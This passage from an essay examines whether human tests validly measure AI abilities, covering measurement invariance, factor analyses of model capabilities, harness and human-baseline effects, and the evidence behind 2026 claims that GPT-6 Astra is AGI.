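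The strongest version of this view, that intelligence can't develop without bodily skill, is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that can prevent them from ever crawling or walking, typically develop normal intelligence. GPT-5, which has no body, earned full marks for mathematics. A weaker version is consistent with both cases. The children still see, touch and affect the world around them, and skill in mathematics does not show that a system can predict what will happen when it pulls on a sleeve, which only some kind of physical test would show.

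Tests that do include coordination can confuse a robot's control with its hardware. A robot with a weak two-fingered gripper might fail to fasten a button however good its control was, and its low score would then reflect the gripper, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Conversely, a very precise arm on a fixed stand can succeed with little correction from its cameras.

One way round this is to give people the same hardware, as in the shirt-folding experiment. Experienced operators failed about a fifth of the time with the industrial arms, so π0.7's similar failure rate is not good evidence that its control was worse than theirs. Burnell and colleagues already ask for people and AI systems to have the same tools, and a robot arm can count as one. To test control fairly, researchers would also have to let the operators practise until they stopped improving, and give them the same camera views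 and information from the arms that the model receives.

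## Whether a test made for people measures the same ability in a machine

Even when human operators and a robot fold shirts with the same arms, the same score could reflect different abilities. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same ability tend to get the same scores in either group. They check for this before comparing groups such as speakers of two languages. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) complain that AI researchers often skip this check.

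### A digit-span test for a person and a model

In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out digits at about one per second and the person repeats them. Most adults manage about seven. Intelligence tests include this task because people who remember more digits also tend to do better at other things, such as arithmetic and reasoning.

Repeating a list of digits tests a person's short-term memory, but a language model can refer back to all the digits in its input while it answers. Repeating 500 digits correctly is therefore closer to copying from a printed list. Deleting the digits before the model answers would not fix the test, because a model with no other way to store them would score zero. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, suggest the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as a rough proxy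 for short-term memory. But developers choose its size, and a large window does not guarantee that a model uses everything in it.

Sühr and colleagues describe the relation between a score and an ability with a simple formula:

score = α + λ × ability + error

Here α (alpha) is the expected score of someone with average ability, and λ (lambda), the loading, is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose that for people α is 7 digits and λ is 1 digit per standard deviation of memory. Someone whose memory is one standard deviation above average should then repeat about 8 digits. If every model repeats 500 digits however good it is at keeping track of information, α is 500 and λ is zero, so the score contains no information about memory. (These numbers are invented.)

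Full measurement invariance requires people and models of the same ability to have the same distribution of scores. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only the same λ, the amount by which the expected score rises with ability. It would let researchers compare the differences among people with the differences among models, but not the average person with the average model. Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they estimate λ and α, the expected score when ability is zero, from how the answers to different questions vary together, separately for each group.

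Among tests made for people, researchers have most thoroughly checked whether personality questionnaires measure the same traits in language models, and the results have been poor. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite, which distorted scores by up to 1.5 points. The models' answers did not group into the five traits found in people, even when a standard check suggested that the answers were reliable.

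A total score can hide such problems. Suppose a model answers "4" to every question on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the questions are worded in reverse, so on those a 4 counts as a 2, and the model's average is 3. Human averages in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would appear to have an ordinary personality.

The scores may also fail to predict behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concludes from similar failures that either models lack personality in the human sense or the tests measure something else in them.

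This evidence applies only partly to tests of ability. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so a habit of agreeing can determine the result. Most ability tests penalise such habits, but some do not. LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the original faux pas test, apparently by defaulting to the answer that the speaker did not know the remark was offensive.

### Whether the mechanism has to match

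Da Pelo and colleagues use "ascription fallacy" to mean inferring that a system works as people do because it performs at a human level. They tested this inference on Centaur, the model trained on human decisions, using a task in which people make two choices in a row to win a reward. Some other language models, given only information about the task's structure and no special training on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A close match to human behaviour therefore can't show which mechanism produced the behaviour.

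Measurement invariance doesn't require people and models to use the same mechanism, just as we can compare the speeds of a bird and an aeroplane even though they fly differently. In practice, a score needs to support the same predictions for people and models. Suppose people who get 90% on questions about viewpoints can nearly always find the right chair in an unfamiliar room. If models that get 90% can do so just as often, the score is useful for comparing them with people. If they often fail, the questions measured something narrower in the models than in people.

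### What factor analysis finds in AI systems

Several lists of dimensions draw on broad abilities suggested by factor analysis of people's test scores. Researchers have since applied the same method to AI systems, treating each model as a test-taker. Burnell, Hao and colleagues made one of the first attempts in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), three years before Ryan Burnell led Google DeepMind's framework. Ilić and Gignac followed with a much larger sample.

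Three newer analyses appeared in 2026: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Kearns's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

| | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
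| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variance, and one for knowledge and reading |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, one of them dominant |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One main component with 90% of the variance |

The general factor seems to be stronger in models than in people, where it usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. The broad abilities below it match the human ones poorly. Ilić and Gignac expected four: reasoning, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of particular subjects. Their four-factor model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and the data supported only one combined factor for knowledge and reading. These two abilities are also closely related in people, correlating at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren,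 so combining them departs less from the human pattern than it seems to.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues found a clearer separation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). But the study tested only 29 models, very few for 27 tests, and its three-factor statistical model fitted the data poorly. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave similar factors.

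### Why the correlations are hard to read

In a group of children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Differences in model size can similarly make test scores correlate. If two tests each correlated at 0.8 with model size and had nothing else in common, their scores would still correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Size alone can't explain the original figure, because it accounted for at most 52% of the variance in any one task and so could produce correlations of only about 0.5, even between the tasks it predicted best. The remaining correlation might reflect a shared ability, but it might also reflect differences in the quality or amount of training data, which parameter counts don't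 measure.

Kearns also argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. When he added size to the analysis and transformed the scores to allow for their S-shaped rise, he found two large factors and a smaller third instead of a single dominant one. But transforming the scores without adding size gave almost the same result, so the dominant factor seems to have depended more on how he treated the scores than on whether he accounted for size.

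Release dates cause a similar problem, because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that the release date predicted, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When he removed the main component, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialised abilities that trade off against one another, but removing a component to which five tests contribute about equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25. The pattern of individual correlations could still be informative.

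The models are also not independent of one another. Many on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals, which is partly why Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. Different companies also train their models on much of the same web text and aim at the same benchmarks. A correlation between mathematics and coding scores may therefore arise because companies train models for both.

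Models could have a jagged profile even if there were a very strong general factor, because factor analysis describes how models differ from one another, not how they compare with people. If every model scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, that ability would have no variance and would drop out of the analysis. The tests in these studies also leave out many human abilities. Ilić and Gignac included no test of spatial ability, and none of the five studies measured hand-eye coordination.

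### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Ilić and Gignac are unsure whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a system has already learned. Chollet (2019) had already based a definition of intelligence on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone doesn't demonstrate intelligence.

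The same chess rating supports different conclusions about a person and a program. In a person, a high rating usually indicates a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used that ability to learn it, and could probably learn other difficult games. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning.

For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

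efficiency = difficulty of generalising to the task / (prior knowledge + experience)

One definition of intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, averaged over a range of tasks. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10 million. A test of skill would rate them equal, but the first would be far more intelligent by this definition.

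The definition is hard to apply to a commercial model, because outsiders rarely know what its training data included. It is also unclear how to count the knowledge that people inherit through evolution. When the task is fixed, skill is still the right thing to measure. For example, a company that needs its invoices checked has little reason to care how many examples the system learned from, unless the invoices change.

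ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles in Chollet's paper, tests learning more directly. A system enters unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions and has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

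This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can learn such environments efficiently, and it weakens the claim that language models can only repeat skills from their training. But the number of actions measures only the experience gained during the test. It excludes what the model learned in training, possibly from many similar games, so the result does not establish its efficiency in Chollet's full sense. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

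### Whether the model or the system takes the test

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from the software around the model. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to infer the same things about the environment again. A person playing the same game remembers what they have inferred, so the 99.9% is probably the fairer figure to compare with people. The standard harness helps when comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same one.

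Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, partly because outsiders may be unable to separate the model from its tools. A score for the model alone would also poorly reflect the product people use. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and people's intelligence is measured without testing each part separately.

Testing a model together with its harness has a drawback, because the model seems to become more intelligent whenever someone improves the harness. By the same reasoning, a person would become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

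Harness software that only preserves the model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the game, but if it contains a strategy for the game, the score also reflects the programmer's intelligence, as it does with a chess program. Researchers could distinguish the two by running the same harness on games its programmer had never seen. If the score fell sharply, much of the skill had come from the programmer. In either case, a score is hard to interpret without a description of the harness.

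### Who the people are

A comparison also depends on the people who took the test, and often very few did. The human score for exploring three connected rooms came from three people, and the human score for FANToM's conversations came from 11 students. Small samples are especially unsuitable for percentiles, which Burnell and colleagues want to use. In a sample of 100 people, whether a system reaches the 99th percentile depends on one or two individuals.

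The people used as the human baseline may also be unrepresentative. Ackerman's participants came from AI alignment groups and may be better than most adults at puzzles about who knows what. If so, comparing models with them makes the models look worse than a representative sample would.

Poor motivation among human participants lowers the human average, which makes a model look better by comparison. Suppose a fifth of paid participants click at random on a test with four options per question, while the rest get 95% right. The human average is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 25 = 81%. A model that scored 88% would beat this average, although it did worse than the average person who tried.

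Researchers can pay people for correct answers or exclude those who fail simple checks. But someone who fails a practice question may have been careless or may have found it hard, and excluding the people who found it hard artificially raises the human score. Choosing questions on which people already agree also raises it, as happened with the films played backwards. Reporting results with and without the exclusions would show how much they change the score.

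### Testing machines like infants and animals

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She thinks researchers lack good methods for measuring it and proposes adapting the ones psychologists use with babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain their behaviour, so experimenters have to rule out alternative explanations one by one.

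Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, and his owner sincerely believed the horse could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans nearly always failed. Hans had been watching for tiny changes in the questioner's posture as he reached the right number, so his correct answers showed a remarkable ability to read posture rather than an ability to do arithmetic.

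Research on infants shows how hard it can be to find the right control. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a shape struggling up a hill, with one character pushing it up and another pushing it down. Most babies then reached for the helper, which suggested that they were judging its behaviour. Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made the climber bounce after being pushed down instead, babies preferred the character that had pushed it down. Hamlin disputed their explanation, but a later replication across dozens of laboratories found no preference for the helper.

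Researchers can check what an AI test measures by changing it, for example by altering false-belief stories or removing the frames from videos. Changing a test can also reveal abilities that the original missed. A baby who knows where a toy is may fail a test that requires reaching for it. Similarly, GPT-4 did badly on faux pas stories until researchers asked which answer was more likely.

Machines are easier to experiment on than people in some ways. Researchers can run a model many times from the same starting point, change a single word of the test and, if the model's weights are available, examine its internal activity. But unlike a baby, a model may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment, so researchers need new material as well as good controls.

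### When a flawed test can still track progress

One reply to all these objections is that a test doesn't have to be valid to be useful. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone is losing weight. In the formula from Sühr and colleagues, α disappears when we subtract one model's score from another's, so apart from random error:

difference in scores = λ × difference in ability

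This works only if α and λ are the same for both models. Suppose a confusing answer format costs every model 10 points but doesn't affect people:

| | Score without the format problem | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 50 |
| New model | 70 | 60 |
| New model, also trained on the format | 70 | 70 |
| People | 75 | 75 |

If a test's unfamiliar format lowers two AI models' scores by 10 points each but doesn't affect people's scores, the test can correctly show that the new model is 10 points better than the old one. But it will put the new model 15 points behind people when the gap should be 5. A constant error like this does no harm when researchers compare similar models, but it distorts every comparison with people. If the developers also train the new model on the format, the test will show an improvement of 20 points, half of which is only familiarity with the format.

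Sühr and colleagues discuss evidence that rankings can hold even when the measurements are flawed. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedure. The models' accuracy changed considerably, but their ranking stayed much the same. Moritz Hardt has argued from such results that benchmarks rank models reliably even if the scores mean little.

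Sühr and colleagues accept this, provided the models learned from the same data. The models in Recht's study largely met that condition, but today's commercial language models do not, and people certainly don't. Other studies found that models' scores on an original test set and a new one can be unrelated or even inversely related.

Progress on a flawed test is most credible when the questions stay private, the harness and grading stay the same, and scores are well below the maximum. Researchers can check whether the improvement carries over to newly written questions. In *ReVSI*, for example, specially trained models gained less on the corrected questions.

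## Using profiles to judge claims that general intelligence has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the release.

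Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, also found that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman could have used OpenAI's own definition, which is based on economically valuable work. But OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

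### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

A week after the release, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The tests range from the Turing test to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and none is generally accepted.

The evidence for Astra covered reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Even within this range, the scores were uneven, with 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on computer use and 41.4% on automating business workflows. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on the other dimensions that researchers have proposed. For the Turing test, AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

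An earlier model's results are a reasonable first guess at what a newer model can do, but further training can make a model worse at something, as it did for the video models that stopped detecting when an object was missing. AGI Society is stricter about borrowing results from a stronger system. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the discovery is not evidence of what Astra can do.

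Of the five dimensions examined above, the evidence about Astra is strongest for spatial perception, where it matches people on flat layouts but is well behind them at locating objects in 3D. For hand-eye coordination, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 29.8% on simulated robot tasks, without a human baseline. Astra seems to have no published scores on the main tests of theory of mind or time perception, and intentionality has no agreed test. A profile of Astra would therefore be mostly blank on these dimensions. Anyone who says Astra has the full human range is guessing about the blanks, though it may still have these abilities.

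### Whether anything essential is missing

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Their developers trained them only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes a lot of knowledge about the world, and the models turned out to do many things nobody had trained them for.

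In people, language is a separate faculty. Patients who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, so mastering language would not seem to give a system every other ability. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly divided in language models.

That is a fair reply, but GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use, including long-term memory storage. If a user asked it to remember a conversation for a month, it could not do so even badly. His view that level is separate from generality can account for a low score, but a zero looks more like a gap in generality.

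Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, two pioneers of AGI research, think current systems still lack something essential. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. This doesn't count much against Astra, because human-level intelligence only requires matching people, and few adults could do what Goertzel does. His more serious complaint is that Astra lacks a creative spark. A profile would show this only if it covered creativity, as the OECD's scales do. OpenAI's mathematical discoveries suggest that some AI systems are creative, but they don't settle whether Astra is.

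Bach objects to the amount of resources current systems need. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better. Astra meets at most a small part of this standard. It solved the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person. But the run cost nearly $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, not counting everything the model read in training. Bach's standard is also well above the human level, so a system could fail it and still be AGI by most definitions.

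Marcus is more cautious than either side. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit models of unfamiliar games, but expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet answered Huang with a different standard, which requires a system to complete at least eight of ten listed tasks. Forrester complains that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that critics who raise the standard this way are moving the goalposts.

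### The forecast of a few remaining bottlenecks

Hendrycks and colleagues think AGI has not arrived, but that only a few identifiable parts are missing. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Hiscott and Adam Khoja, who had worked on the AGI definition, judged how hard it would be to recover each of the points GPT-5 had lost. They expected ordinary research and engineering to be enough for vision, hearing, speed, working memory and hallucination (stating false information with confidence). They expected only long-term memory storage to need a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

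Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast depends largely on memory, because ten of the 43 points GPT-5 missed were for long-term storage. A system that gained the other 33 points would score only 90%, so to pass 95% it would also need more than half the points for storage.

A year later, the forecast for vision looks accurate. GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of combining several views of a place, and Astra has since scored 84% on a smaller version. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 44.8% on reading charts and Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%. Khoja and Hiscott also thought that models lost points on visual puzzles mainly because they saw them badly, since the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on one such test when given the puzzles as text. The newer results don't measure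 progress on two other bottlenecks Khoja and Hiscott named, hallucination and judging whether a filmed event is physically possible.

Memory is harder to judge because developers have found ways to compensate for models' lack of it. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. Khoja and Hiscott meant something else by memory, perhaps lasting changes to the model's own parameters. They called the use of very long prompts a "capability contortion" and thought it would not work over weeks or months.

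Hendrycks and colleagues would have to decide whether good notes count as memory before anyone could say whether a 2026 model is close to 95%. If notes count, the breakthrough they expected may be unnecessary, but if notes don't count, a model could do months of useful work and still score zero for storage.

### A yardstick based on work

Another approach skips the list of abilities and tests whether a system can do people's jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. In one project, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Claude Fable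 5 made a much better ring than earlier AI models, but the prongs were too crude for a professional job.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Astra, the model behind the September announcements, scored 20.8%, or 50 of 240 projects.

Better models account for only part of the rise. By the time the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, it was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. The model probably accounts for more of the latest jump, since Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9% in Anthropic's table.

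The agent competes with a different specialist on every project, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean it has 41.3% of human ability. Hardly anyone could redesign a ring, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan to a professional standard, and most adults would probably score well below Fable 5.2. Hendrycks and colleagues measure systems against one well-educated adult and distinguish this from what they call "economy-level AI". A low score on the index therefore doesn't show that a system falls short of their definition. OpenAI's definition is about work, so Astra's 20.8% is evidence that Astra doesn't meet it.

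Tests of work also have gaps. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the official list of American occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had even one task with at least five test questions, including 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. These benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

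### Whether a weak dimension predicts failure at work

A profile would be more useful if it showed which jobs a system will fail at, and Burnell and colleagues think it should. For example, they expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will do badly in complicated dealings with people. But they say "empirical work is still needed" to demonstrate such links.

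Comparing models with one another doesn't get very far. These are four models' results from Anthropic's table, in per cent:

| | Remote Labor Index | Simulated robotics | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 64.9 | 49.1 | 89.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 | 29.8 | 42.8 | 79.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9 | 27.6 | 32.4 | 83.5 |

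The robotics and coding scores both put the models in the same order as the Remote Labor Index, although remote freelance work doesn't involve controlling robots. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so almost any test will seem to predict success at work, and the comparison can't show which weakness causes which failure.

Comparing different projects done by the same model would be more informative. Researchers could rate each project for the abilities it requires, as Zhou and colleagues did with benchmark questions, and check whether a model with poor hearing fails more audio projects than its results on other projects would suggest. Zhou and colleagues' ratings helped predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks, but such ratings may not work as well for projects, which involve more than answering test questions.

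Two examples from the Center for AI Safety fit the idea. A skilled professional can quickly transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, but the agents the center tested could do neither. Transcription depends on hearing, and playtesting depends on timing and quick reactions, all of which are weak areas in published profiles. The center also found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, so the kind of work seems to matter more than the amount. But two examples are too few to test the idea, and other projects may have failed for reasons unrelated to these abilities.

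Studies of ordinary office work suggest what some of those reasons might be. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, averaging 65% of the available marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two newer models, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

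Hong and colleagues offer three explanations for such gaps between performance on benchmarks and at work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones, rather than models from people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. None of these explanations involves a missing mental ability, so a model with a good profile could do badly at work because the profile overstated its abilities.

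Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different companies failed the same office task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka attributes this to shared trouble understanding company policies. That would be a weakness in comprehension, which profiles of language models usually show as a strength. The reading tests may be too easy, or the policies may depend on office knowledge that reading tests don't include.

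### Two totals that give the wrong impression

Two invented systems show why a total is a poor guide to a particular job. The first has full marks in nine of the ten domains and six points out of ten for memory retrieval, because it sometimes makes things up. Its total is 96%, just above the level in Khoja's forecast. A law firm asks it to write briefs from memory, each citing 40 earlier cases, and 5% of the cases it cites do not exist. If the errors are independent, the chance that a brief contains no invented case is:

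0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

Each brief depends on accurate recall 40 times, so about 87% of the briefs will contain at least one error, and the firm can't file those. Yet the weakness lowers the system's total score by only four points.

The second system has full marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage, so its total is 90%. An accountancy firm uses it to prepare invoices for 60 clients, each of whom has asked once for something unusual, such as billing in euros. The system loses every request when the session ends, so the firm adds software that saves the requests to a file and puts the file in the prompt each morning. A current model can easily read 60 short notes, and the invoices are correct, although the system's own memory has not improved.

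The system with the lower total is now more useful. A searchable database of real cases might help the first system in much the same way. Burnell and colleagues therefore hold that cognitive tests can't replace testing the whole system, including its tools, on the work it will actually do. They see the two as complementary, since a profile can help explain why a system failed.

The file of notes works because a client's request fits in a sentence and someone has set up the software to save it. Notes would be much less help to a system learning to tune pianos, which has to learn from practice what a slightly flat string sounds like. A system that scored zero for memory storage might be unable to learn that job.
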